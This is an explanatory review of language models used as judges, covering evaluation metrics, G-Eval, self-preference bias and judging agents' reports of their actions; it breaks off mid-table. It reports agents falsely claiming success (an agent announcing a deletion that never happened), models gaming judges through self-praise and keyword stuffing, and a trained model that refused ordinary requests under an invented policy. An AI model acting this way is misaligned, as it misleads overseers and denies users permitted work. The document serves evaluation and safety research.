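# Language models as judges: criticisms from text generation and how far they apply to agents' reports of their actions

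## How language models are used as judges, and how a judge is tested

A language-model judge is a language model that grades another model's output by scoring it, ranking it against a rival output, or passing or failing it. In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) define the practice more broadly, as using such models to evaluate objects, actions or decisions against set rules, criteria or preferences. The practice developed in natural language generation, the study of programs that write summaries, translations, stories and chat replies. Developers now also use judges to evaluate AI agents, which edit files, send emails and change databases. These judges often have to decide whether an agent did what it reported.

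### Why the method spread

For about two decades, researchers graded generated text largely with word-overlap scores. BLEU (2002) and ROUGE (2004) count the words and short word sequences that a generated text shares with a reference text, usually written by a person. BLEU is roughly the fraction of the generated text's sequences that appear in the reference, while ROUGE, in its common form, is the fraction of the reference's sequences that appear in the generated text.

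Both are fast, cheap and repeatable, but both can easily give a wrong score. If the reference is "The bank closes at noon on Friday", the sentence "The bank closes at noon on Monday" matches six of its seven words but is false, while "You have until midday on Fridays to visit the branch" is right but matches almost none of them. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017) compared a wide range of automatic metrics with human ratings and found only a weak relation, when up to 60% of research in the field relied on such metrics. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) adds that they miss factual errors such as wrong names and numbers. Researchers knew most of this but kept using the metrics because, according to *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020), they had no feasible alternative.

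Asking people to judge text is slow and expensive. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) paid an English teacher US$140 to rate 200 short stories, and the human ratings took over a week to collect, including recruitment. The best language model they used for the same job cost under US$5 and took a few hours.

In an early experiment by Chiang and Lee, three teachers and four language models rated 200 stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, an older text generator, from 1 to 5 on grammar, cohesion, likability and relevance to the prompt. The two weaker models showed no clear preference for the human stories. The two stronger ones, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, preferred them, as the teachers did, but the size of the preference differed a lot. On likability, the teachers rated the human stories 1.19 points higher than GPT-2's, while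 text-davinci-003 rated them only 0.15 points higher. Chiang and Lee recommended using language models as judges for a quick check during development, followed by human evaluation before a system goes live. They warned against using such judges for tasks that involve factual knowledge, since a model's knowledge may be wrong.

### Forms of judging

A judge can grade one text at a time, usually on a scale such as 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. It can compare two texts and pick the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. It can also answer a yes/no question about a text, which amounts to pass or fail, or rank a whole list, which is common in search. According to Gu and colleagues, judges agree with people more closely when they compare two texts than when they give scores.

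Different forms of judging can give inconsistent results. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, note that a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4, then choose the lower-scored answer in a direct comparison. It may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. A result in one form is therefore weak evidence about results in another.

A separate choice is what the judge gets to compare the text with. Here is a simple prompt for scoring a summary:

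> Article: [text]. Reference summary: [text]. Summary to grade: [text]. How accurate is the summary to grade, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best)? Reply with the number only.

Judging is reference-based when the judge sees a known good answer, such as a reference summary of an article. Without that summary, the judging is reference-free, even if the judge still has the article. Sources and references are easy to confuse. *Leveraging Large Language Models for NLG Evaluation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) writes an evaluation as E = f(h, s, r), where h is the text being evaluated, s is the source material it is based on and r is the reference. A reference-free judge has no r, but it may have a lot of source material or none.

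A reference-based judge depends on the quality and variety of its references, and may mark down a good answer that differs from them. A reference-free judge has to supply its own standard, so it does badly in domains where it has little knowledge. Open-ended writing often has no single right answer to use as a reference, which is why so much judging of text is reference-free.

### How researchers test a judge

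In text generation, researchers nearly always test a judge by comparing its grades with human grades. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because models are used as judges when human grading is hard to do well, yet they are tested against human grading. Human grades can be an unreliable standard. In Chiang and Lee's experiment, all three teachers gave the same likability rating to only 9.5% of the human-written stories, so a judge that differs from the teachers' average on one story is not necessarily wrong.

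Several measures of agreement and error are common in this literature, and they can give quite different impressions of the same judge. The examples below use invented numbers.

Rank correlation measures how closely a judge's ordering of texts matches people's. Suppose a person scores four summaries A, B, C and D at 5, 4, 2 and 1, and a judge scores them 9, 7, 8 and 3 on a ten-point scale. The judge orders five of the six pairs as the person does and reverses one, B and C. Kendall's tau is the number of matching pairs minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by all pairs, which here is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Spearman's rho, which uses the differences in rank, gives 0.80 on the same data. Both run from −1 (opposite order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order), and neither is affected by a judge being generally harsh or lenient.

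Chiang and Lee found that tau between text-davinci-003's ratings and the teachers' ranged from 0.12 for grammar to 0.43 for relevance. The model reliably put human stories above GPT-2 stories on average, but it was a rather poor guide to which individual stories the teachers thought more grammatical, since it is much easier to agree about group averages than about individual cases.

The natural measure for pass/fail verdicts is the share of cases on which the judge and a person agree, but this is misleading when nearly everything passes. Suppose a person and a judge each pass 90 of 100 replies, and they agree on 82 passes and 2 fails. Their agreement is 84%, but two graders who each passed 90% of replies at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance, which here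 is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, so this judge agrees with the person only slightly more than chance would predict.

Kappa treats the two graders alike. Where the human label counts as the truth, it is more useful to know which errors the judge makes. Take 100 summaries, of which 20 contain a factual error, and a judge whose job is to flag the faulty ones:

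| | Judge flags | Judge does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| 20 faulty summaries | 15 | 5 |
| 80 sound summaries | 10 | 70 |

Recall is the share of faulty summaries that the judge flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, here 15 of 25, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of sound summaries that it wrongly flags, here 10 of 80, or 12.5%.

These figures depend on what counts as a positive. If the judge's job is to find *sound* summaries, the same table gives a recall of 87.5% (70 of 80), a precision of 93% (70 of 75) and a false positive rate of 25% (5 of 20). Precision also depends on how common the positives are, so a judge that did well on a balanced test set can raise mostly false alarms when errors are rare. If the judge flags errors with the same 75% recall and 12.5% false positive rate as before, but only 20 summaries in 1,000 are faulty,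 it raises 15 correct flags and about 122 false ones, and precision drops to 11%.

Some judges return a suspicion score instead of a verdict, so someone has to choose a cut-off above which to flag a case. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates such a judge without requiring a cut-off. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. If two faulty summaries get suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound ones get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the faulty summary scores higher in five of the six faulty–sound pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A good cut-off may exist when AUROC is high, but someone still has to find it.

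### Agents, and what they report

An agent is a language model that acts through tools. It might query a database, read the result and decide on the next step, continuing until it stops. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the maker of the Claude models, distinguishes two things that a grader might look at. The trajectory (or transcript) is the full record of a run, including every message, tool call and result. The outcome is the final state of the environment, such as the contents of files, databases or web pages. An agent may finish by telling a customer that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. That closing message is the agent's report, meaning what it tells its user or supervisor about what it did and achieved.

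When a program can inspect the environment, it can grade the run with a state check, which compares the environment after the run with what the task required. WebArena, a test of agents that use web browsers, checks the site's own records to confirm that an order went through, rather than relying on a confirmation page. State checks are more reliable than opinions, but they can still be wrong because somebody has to write down the required state. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which the check marked a run by its model Opus 4.5 as a failure, even though the model had found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result than the test's designers had planned for.

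Many deployed agents do tasks for which nobody has written a state check, so their users have only the agent's report of what it did. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident from February 2026 that shows what can go wrong. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make several agents misbehave. The agents had their own email accounts, chat access and control of a virtual machine. Natalie Shapira emailed a fictional password to Ash, an agent that belonged to Chris Wendler, and asked it to keep the secret. She later asked it to delete the message.

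Ash's email program had no delete command. Ash listed some workarounds, including a reset of the whole account, which it called a "nuclear" option. Shapira approved the reset, then approved it again when Ash asked a second time. Ash then reported that the reset was complete and the secret was gone. It had wiped only the email setup on its own machine, and when Wendler opened the mailbox on the provider's website, the message containing the secret was still there. Ash had also lost access to its email until Wendler reinstalled the software.

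Ash reported a reset and a deletion. The reset had happened, at least locally, but the deletion had not. A judge reading the conversation might have become suspicious, because the agent had earlier admitted it could not delete single messages. But the only way to be sure was to check the mailbox, which was not on the agent's machine.

Shapira and colleagues describe this as a recurring pattern and say it is worse than an ordinary chatbot error because a wrong report leaves a false record of the system's state, on which people and other agents may then act. The incident proves that such reports occur, but they were looking for examples of failure and did not estimate how common the pattern is. In the web version, they add that their setup ignored the security recommendations of OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents. Researchers have since measured how often customer-service and app agents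 claim a success they did not achieve.

### Three questions about one run

A judge looking at Ash's run could be answering any of three questions. Is the text good? Did the task succeed? Is the report true? Ash's announcement was clear and easy to read, the task had failed, and the report was false on the point that mattered to Shapira. Other combinations are just as possible. Suppose a customer-service agent has to refund $60 for a broken lamp:

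| What the agent did | What it told the customer | Text good? | Task succeeded? | Report true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issued no refund | Politely and clearly, that it had refunded the $60 | Yes | No | No |
| Tried, but the payment system rejected the refund | Politely and clearly, that the payment system had rejected the refund | Yes | No | Yes |
| Refunded $60 | "refnd 60 dnoe" | No | Yes | Yes |
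| Refunded $60 without opening the order history | Politely and clearly, that it had checked the order history and refunded $60 | Yes | Yes | No |

If an agent reports only "I have finished the task", the report is true exactly when the task succeeded, so one check of the final state is enough to establish both. Most reports claim more than that. In the last row, the money arrived but the agent gave a false account of its work, which a check of the final state would miss. In the second row, the agent honestly admits failure, but a grader that rewards only success would give it the same mark as a false claim of success.

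Anthropic outlines a refund test that measures some aspects of an agent's performance separately. A language model grades whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly, while a state check looks up whether the refund went through. A single judge that reads the final message and answers "did the agent do well?" combines all these aspects into one verdict, so its users cannot tell which of them it assessed.

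The best-known criticism of language-model judges dates from 2023 and concerns how they grade the quality of text. Liu and colleagues, who introduced G-Eval, a method of scoring summaries with GPT-4, warned that such a judge may favour text written by language models over text written by people. Other researchers found that grades could shift with the length of the answers or the order in which the judge saw them. An agent's report of its actions is also text written by a language model, and it is usually fluent and confident, so there is reason to expect the same errors. But whether an agent issued a refund is a matter of fact, and a judge with access to the payment records can check it.

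## G-Eval: scoring summaries with GPT-4

Critics of language-model judges often cite "Liu et al. (2023)", but that citation can refer to three different papers. *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, by Yiqi Liu, Moosavi and Lin, is about self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate its own model's writing. *Evaluate What You Can't Evaluate*, by Yongkang Liu and colleagues, is about judges that lack the knowledge to check an answer. The third paper is *G-EVAL*, by Yang Liu, Iter and colleagues at Microsoft.

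### How the method works

Suppose a developer wants to score the coherence of a news summary. The prompt first describes the task, which is to rate one summary of an article on one metric. It then defines coherence, scored from 1 to 5, as "the collective quality of all sentences". Under this definition, a good summary should build from one sentence to the next and not just pile up related information.

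The developer then adds the line "Evaluation Steps:" and lets the model continue. For coherence, the model wrote three steps: find the article's main topic and key points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and give a score from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues call this automatic chain of thought, after the technique of having a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. With the automatic version, nobody has to write detailed instructions for each new metric.

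The finished prompt contains the description, the definition, the steps, the article and the summary. It ends with a form where the judge fills in a number after the word "Coherence". G-Eval is reference-free, though the judge sees the source article.

A single number from 1 to 5 makes a rather crude score. Liu and colleagues noticed that one digit, such as 3, often dominated, and that the models returned whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. Many summaries therefore tied. Their solution was to use the probability that the model gives to each possible score:

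> score = Σ p(sᵢ) · sᵢ

Here the sᵢ are the permitted scores and p(sᵢ) is the probability of each. Take two summaries with these invented probabilities:

| | p(1) | p(2) | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Most likely score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 3 | 3.2 |
| Summary B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 3 | 2.8 |

For A, the sum is 0.1 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.2. If the judge gave only its most likely score, both summaries would get a 3. Their weighted scores differ because the judge's second most likely score was 4 for A and 2 for B.

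GPT-4 did not output its probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues asked it for each score 20 times and used how often each number came up instead. For summary A, the 20 scores might be two 2s, twelve 3s and six 4s, which again average 3.2.

### How well it agrees with people

Liu and colleagues tested G-Eval mainly on SummEval, a collection of news summaries that people had rated for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The strongest earlier method was UniEval, a smaller language model that grades a text by answering questions about it. These are the average correlations with the human ratings:

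| Method | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (overlap of single words) | 0.192 | 0.150 |
| UniEval | 0.474 | 0.377 |
| GPT-4, asked only for a score from 1 to 5 | 0.479 | 0.377 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.514 | 0.418 |

The reported averages for GPT-4 don't match the scores on the four aspects, and the discrepancy is unexplained. G-Eval's rho was 0.582, 0.507, 0.506 and 0.547, which average 0.536, not the reported 0.514. The scores for GPT-4 with a one-line request average 0.465, not 0.479, while UniEval's average is correct. With either set of averages, G-Eval comes first and GPT-4 with the one-line request is about level with UniEval. Much of G-Eval's performance therefore comes from GPT-4 itself, and the instructions, steps and weighting add a moderate amount.

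G-Eval's correlation of 0.514 with human ratings was a good result in 2023, but it is only weak evidence about any single summary. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.418 means that G-Eval and people put about 71% of pairs in the same order, compared with about 69% for UniEval and 50% for guessing. If G-Eval scores one summary at 3.2 and another at 2.8, there is a substantial chance that people would rate the second one higher.

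The weighting had mixed results. It raised GPT-4's rho only from 0.502 to 0.514, though it helped the older GPT-3.5 more (0.346 to 0.401). GPT-4's tau fell from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to ties, which their calculation counts neither for nor against a judge, so a judge that gives many summaries the same score avoids some errors.

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, tested G-Eval's components with ChatGPT because they had little access to GPT-4. They used Pearson's r, which measures correlation between scores rather than their ranks. The self-written steps raised r for coherence from 0.344 to 0.450 but lowered it for fluency from 0.361 to 0.319. On a set of dialogues, the steps made no significant difference to three of four aspects and made the fourth worse. This is not very surprising, because the steps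 often just paraphrase the criteria.

G-Eval's form asks for only a number, which lowered the correlation with human ratings, at least for ChatGPT. When Chiang and Lee asked ChatGPT to analyse the summary before scoring it, without any self-written steps, r for coherence rose from 0.344 to 0.635. G-Eval was also sensitive to temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. Its correlations were much lower at 0.3 than at 1.0, probably because 20 nearly identical answers produce the ties that averaging was meant to break. Correlations for the prompts that asked for an explanation hardly changed with temperature.

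One test in the G-Eval paper is closer to fact-checking than to grading style. It uses QAGS, a collection of summaries in which people marked statements that the article did not support. G-Eval's correlation with the human judgments (rho) was 0.611 with GPT-4 but only 0.461 with GPT-3.5, compared with 0.575 for UniEval. Both models were given the article, so GPT-3.5 failed to make good use of evidence it already had. On dialogue, the two models scored about the same (0.588 and 0.585). Checking claims against a source seems to depend more on the strength of the judge than grading a chat reply does.

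### The bias test

Liu and colleagues tested whether G-Eval favours text written by language models, because a systematic preference, unlike random errors on single summaries, does not average out when a judge compares two systems over hundreds of texts.

Liu and colleagues used summaries from *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023). For that paper, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues had paid freelance writers $4 per article for summaries of about 50 words and used GPT-3.5 to summarise the same articles. Six people then compared 100 pairs without knowing who had written which summary. Liu and colleagues sorted the pairs by whether people preferred the human summary, preferred the GPT-3.5 summary or rated them equal, and used G-Eval with GPT-4 to score all the summaries.

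G-Eval gave GPT-3.5's summaries a higher average score than the human ones in every group, including the one where people preferred the human summaries. Its scores did follow people's preferences to some extent, since it scored the human summaries higher where people preferred them than where they did not. All the averages lay between 3.75 and 4 on a five-point scale, so the gaps were small, at most a quarter of a point.

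These results are weak evidence that GPT-4 overruled people in favour of another language model because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the six people barely agreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like kappa but works with any number of graders, was 0.07 for overall preference. It was 0.32 when Zhang and colleagues asked instead which summary contained more facts. With an alpha of 0.07, the group in which "people preferred the human summary" largely reflects individual taste, and six other people might have sorted the same pairs quite differently.

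Over all the pairs, people preferred the two kinds of summary about equally often, but G-Eval consistently favoured GPT-3.5's. The low agreement does not explain this preference, which would remain even if the labels were pure noise.

GPT-4 was judging summaries written by GPT-3.5, so the cause cannot be self-preference in the strict sense. Liu and colleagues assume that the two models generate text in similar ways, and suggest that a model may apply the same criteria for a good summary when it writes and when it grades. This is plausible, but GPT-3.5 was the only model whose summaries were tested, so the results cannot distinguish a preference for OpenAI's models from a preference for machine-written text in general.

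GPT-4's preference for GPT-3.5's summaries might also be a preference for their style. Length is an unlikely explanation, because the summaries averaged 53.2 words for the writers and 52.0 for GPT-3.5. But Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 copied far more from the articles. Its copied passages averaged 12.1 words, against 2.07 for the freelance writers, who mostly paraphrased. G-Eval's instructions tell the judge to compare the summary with the article, and copied wording makes a match easy to find. The preference is not limited to language models, since one of the six people, a freelance writer who paraphrased heavily, also preferred GPT-3.5's summaries 57% of the time.

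The experiment therefore shows only that six people, as a group, had no preference between the two sets of summaries, while GPT-4 had a small one. Liu and colleagues call their work preliminary. Later tests of self-preference have better controls. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) found that only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant once they allowed for judges' general unreliability on hard questions.

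The main purpose of the G-Eval paper was to promote a language-model judge, which people who cite it as a criticism of such judges sometimes forget. In the abstract, Liu and colleagues say that G-Eval outperforms all previous methods "by a large margin", and they mention the possible bias in the last sentence. The two claims are compatible, because a judge can follow human ratings better than any rival and still have a preference that matters in some uses. Liu and colleagues named the use that worried them most.

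### When the score becomes the target

Liu and colleagues were concerned about using language-model judges in training. Reinforcement learning scores a model's answers and makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the scores come from a language-model judge, they warned, models may reinforce themselves and overfit to their own criteria instead of the real ones. They did not test this, but others have since done so and found many cases of reward hacking, in which the score goes up but the quality it is supposed to measure does not.

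A judge's score stops being a good measure of a system once the system uses that same judge, even if the system isn't trained on the scores. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, took the 60 best entries from a 2024 contest for search systems and reordered their results with Umbrela, a language-model judge of relevance. The reordering improved the results according to human labels. But when they also used Umbrela to evaluate the reordered results, its labels and the human labels ranked 18% of pairs of systems differently, up from 8% for the original entries. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with Umbrela's labels but 0.68 to 0.72 with human ones. Using a judge to improve a system can be sensible, but a different judge or a person then has to measure the improvement.

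Training a model to maximize a judge's score tests that score much harder than evaluation does. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Yixin Liu and colleagues (2026) used G-Eval's probability-weighted sum as the reward, on a scale from 0 to 9. They treated a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller models to imitate its grades. One of these judges reached an alpha of 0.88 with gpt-oss-120b, which is excellent agreement. Yet models trained on such judges' scores eventually received nearly perfect marks from the judges while their marks from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges only delayed this. High agreement on a fixed set of answers did not prevent it, because training pushed the models toward answers that the judges overrated.

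Judges that reasoned before scoring only appeared to solve the problem. The trained models' marks from gpt-oss-120b rose as well, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that one model had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a policy that forbade them and add a note praising its own refusal. This fooled gpt-oss-120b, and warnings in its prompt did not help. It also worked on a public test with a different judge, GPT-4.1, which preferred the model's creative writing to that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The scores from three different judges, taken alone, would therefore have made the training look successful.

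A better judge helps if the task and criteria are specific enough. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and science questions. The judge marked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question, and three leading models from different companies rechecked the marks. With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the share of newly earned credits that all three models rejected on medical questions rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

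The rubrics were also a problem. The three models compared medical answers from the untrained model and the model trained with the stronger judge. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but the untrained model's on 78.4% when they didn't. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including particular content, and very little penalised errors or padding. The trained model's answers became more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. The final judgement came from language models, which may make the same mistakes as each other, though the three agreed with human experts on single criteria about as well as experts typically agree with each other.

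### Learning to claim success

Several of these systems learned to generate claims that their own work was good. This is the form of reward hacking that matters most for agents' reports, because a model can easily generate a claim of success, and that claim may be the judge's only evidence.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately biased a judge's score by adding a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer contained self-praise. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the score with and without this bonus. Training without the bonus raised the model's result on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with it lowered the result from 42.8 to 36.1.

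Wang and colleagues planted four biases in each of two tasks. Hacking did not appear in two of the eight combinations, perhaps because the rewarded behaviour was too rare for the model to discover. In an instruction-following task, self-praise took 478 training steps to become common, while a bonus for particular words took 116. Early in training, answers that praised themselves tended to be worse than others, so the ordinary part of the reward initially discouraged self-praise. A short training run could therefore show no hacking even though the judge was exploitable.

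*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, describes the same behaviour arising without being planted. The team trained a language model to simulate the environments in which agents work, so that other agents can practise on it. The simulator predicts what a real terminal, database or web page would return in response to an agent's command. A judge scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. For some of the data, a program also checked whether the prediction was right. The team weighted the judge's score and the program's check 9 to 1.

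The simulator learned to insert assurances into its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Both raised its score without making the simulation more accurate. The simulator was not reporting on its own actions, but this is in one respect worse than an agent exaggerating its success, because an agent's report can be checked against what the tools returned, whereas here the false assurance is in the tool's output itself. An agent that practises on such a simulator could learn to expect success from commands that would really fail.

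The team responded in three ways. They based part of the reward on the program's check, which wording could not influence. They instructed the judge to separate content with one correct value from content that can vary, and to require an exact match for the former, so that self-praise there could not raise the score. They also gave the judge only the predicted output, without the simulator's reasoning, where the simulator might also have praised itself. These measures limit the effect of self-praise on the judge, and work best when there is a correct output to compare with, which is often the case for a terminal command but seldom for a summary.

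*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that learned, while training on rubric scores, to state in its answers that they were correct or met the criteria. The researchers had another language model, Qwen3-32B, regrade answers containing such claims and quote the text that supported each mark. The average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Because these answers were selected for their suspicious claims, the drop does not show how inflated the scores were overall. It does show that a judge can catch much of the inflation if it has to point to evidence.

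Changing a prompt can have the same effect as changing a model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser repeatedly revised an agent's prompt to raise a judge's score for the agent's explanations. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, and the revised prompt made every explanation begin with a stock passage full of them. This raised the score even though the passage was meaningless. Tuning had also made the judge look more accurate than it was. Its developers had tuned it on 15 cases until it matched human labels 80% of the time, but it matched only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

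## Self-preference: do judges favour their own model's writing?

Self-preference is hard to demonstrate because a strong model that rates its own answers highly may be right. Most research on the subject since 2023 has been about distinguishing bias from justified preference. Self-preference can also extend to other models from the judge's family.

### Scoring a text by its probability

An early systematic test was *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, by Yiqi Liu, Moosavi and Lin. Their evaluators did not answer questions about a summary. Each one calculated how probable the summary was according to a language model:

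> score(h) = Σ log p(hₜ | h₁ … hₜ₋₁, S)

Here h is the summary, hₜ is its t-th word or word piece, and S is the text given to the model first, which is the article in reference-free scoring and a human-written summary in reference-based scoring. Suppose the three words of a very short summary have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8. Their product is 0.16, and the sum of their logarithms, which is the score, is −1.8. Another wording with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 has a product of 0.03 and a score of −3.5, so the first wording scores higher.

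Liu, Moosavi and Lin used 20 evaluators, built on BART, T5, GPT and Cohere models of various sizes. The same models also summarised 500 articles from each of two news collections. Evaluators tended to give their highest scores to summaries by their own model, most clearly when they had no reference summary. T5 evaluators also favoured other T5 models. However, T5 evaluators with extra training on XSUM, a collection of one-sentence summaries, preferred BART models with that training to T5 models without it. The evaluators seem to have favoured text that resembled their own, whichever model wrote it.

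This result is almost true by definition. A language model writes by choosing words it considers probable, so its own text will score well when the same model adds up those probabilities. This probably also explains why references weakened the effect. When S is the article, the evaluator recalculates much the same probabilities that produced the summary, but when S is a reference, it calculates different ones.

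The experiment also gives little information about the size of the preference, because the researchers rescaled each evaluator's scores so that the worst model got 0 and the best got 1. Koyama, Wada and colleagues point out in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) that this can hide a bias. If an evaluator raises its own model's score from far below the others to just below them, the model still gets 0.

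The argument from probability does not show that a judge prompted for a verdict will favour its own text. G-Eval, for example, uses the probability that GPT-4 assigns to a score such as "4", not the probability of the words in the summary. A model could assign a very low probability to a poem's wording and still give the poem top marks. Whether prompted judges favour their own text therefore has to be tested.

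### Familiar text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, first released in 2024, tested for this bias using votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers. They asked eight models to judge the same pairs. When people preferred GPT-4's answer to another model's, GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of 1,960 cases (94.5%). When people preferred the other answer, GPT-4 agreed in only 118 of 278 (42.4%). This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest for any of the eight judges. Three judges showed the reverse pattern, agreeing with people more often when people preferred the other model's answer.

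This measure exaggerates the bias of a strong model. GPT-4 won 88% of these votes, so a small share of careless votes would account for many of its apparent losses. If people picked the worse answer by mistake in 5% of comparisons, even a perfect judge would show a difference of about 0.36.

Wataoka and colleagues suggested that judges favour familiar text, which they measured with perplexity. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric average of the probabilities the model gives to each word, so a low value means that the text is easy for the model to predict. The two wordings above have perplexities of about 1.8 and 3.2. Most of the open models they tested favoured low-perplexity answers, and four of the six did so more strongly than people. At a given perplexity, most also treated their own answers much like those of other models. Self-preference may therefore be a side effect of a preference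 for familiar text. But the researchers could not get perplexities from GPT-4, so they could not test this explanation on the model with the largest measured bias.

### Answers that are right or wrong

Votes on chat answers are partly a matter of taste. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead used maths problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and programming tasks, whose answers a program can check. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. Models that solved more problems were also better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90.

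Chen and colleagues call a judge's preference for its own answer legitimate when that answer is right, and harmful when it is wrong and the other answer is right. On maths questions where only one answer was right, 96.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself were legitimate. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still voted for itself 86% of the time.

Both figures can be true because the model was seldom wrong when its rival was right. In an invented example of 1,000 pairs, each with one right answer, the judge's own answer is right in 960, and it votes for itself in all of them. In the other 40 its answer is wrong, but it still votes for itself in 34. So 96.6% of its votes for itself are right (960 of 994), but it catches only 6 of its 40 mistakes. Stronger models made fewer mistakes in this experiment but tended to be worse at recognising the ones they made.

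Even the 86% does not prove that the judge favours itself. The judge had already failed to solve these problems, and whatever misled it could also lead it to accept another model's wrong answer. Roytburg and colleagues designed a control for this. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 42 and the judge answered 36. When the judge compares the two solutions, it gives a 60% probability to its own being better. The researchers then replace the judge's solution with another model's wrong solution, which gives 40. If the judge gives this one a 50% probability of being better than the right solution, then 50 of the original 60 points had nothing to do with who wrote the solution, and only the other 10 count as self-preference.

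They applied the control to repeats of four earlier studies. On average it explained away 89.6% of the measured self-preference and left 10.4%. The abstract is easy to misread as saying that 89.6% survived, but the introduction and conclusion are clear. The average hides large differences between judges. In this selection, the middle column is the first minus the last:

| Judge and task | Probability given to its own worse answer | Probability given to other models' worse answers | Difference |
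|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, knowledge questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, knowledge questions | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B, maths | 42.7% | 41.3% | +1.4 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

The two large judges at the top seem to favour their own answers. Gemma's apparent self-preference almost disappears, and GPT-4 judged its own worse summaries more harshly than those of other models.

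The control is imperfect because two wrong answers may not be equally convincing, and for the summaries another language model decided which was worse. If a replacement answer comes from the judge's own family, the control also subtracts any preference for that family. Still, it changes what the earlier results mean. When a judge cannot answer a question itself, its main problem is usually that it cannot recognise the right answer, whoever wrote it.

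The control also weakens the case for a popular remedy, having judges reason at length before the verdict. Chen and colleagues found that harmful self-preference fell when judges did this. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found that it helped only in some cases, and that Qwen judges seemed to favour themselves more.

### Measuring the bias when there is no right answer

Open-ended writing requires another way to hold quality constant. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts an independent "gold" judgment from the score that a judge gives its own answer. If the judge gives its answer 8 and the gold judgment is 7, the bias is one point. This estimate is only as accurate as the gold judgment, which often comes from other language models.

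*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on pairs of equally good answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers by 20 models to 100 questions, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. The researchers measured how often a judge picked its own answer from such pairs, then subtracted a baseline measured on pairs that did not include its answers. More capable models were often no less biased, and sometimes more so. Having judges compare answers on one quality at a time, instead of giving one overall verdict, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

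A third approach is to keep the text the same and change the judge. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four families of open models compare answers from the same four families, though no judge saw its own answers. "Support" here is the average share of the vote that a family's answers received:

| Family of the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference (points) |
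|---|---|---|---|
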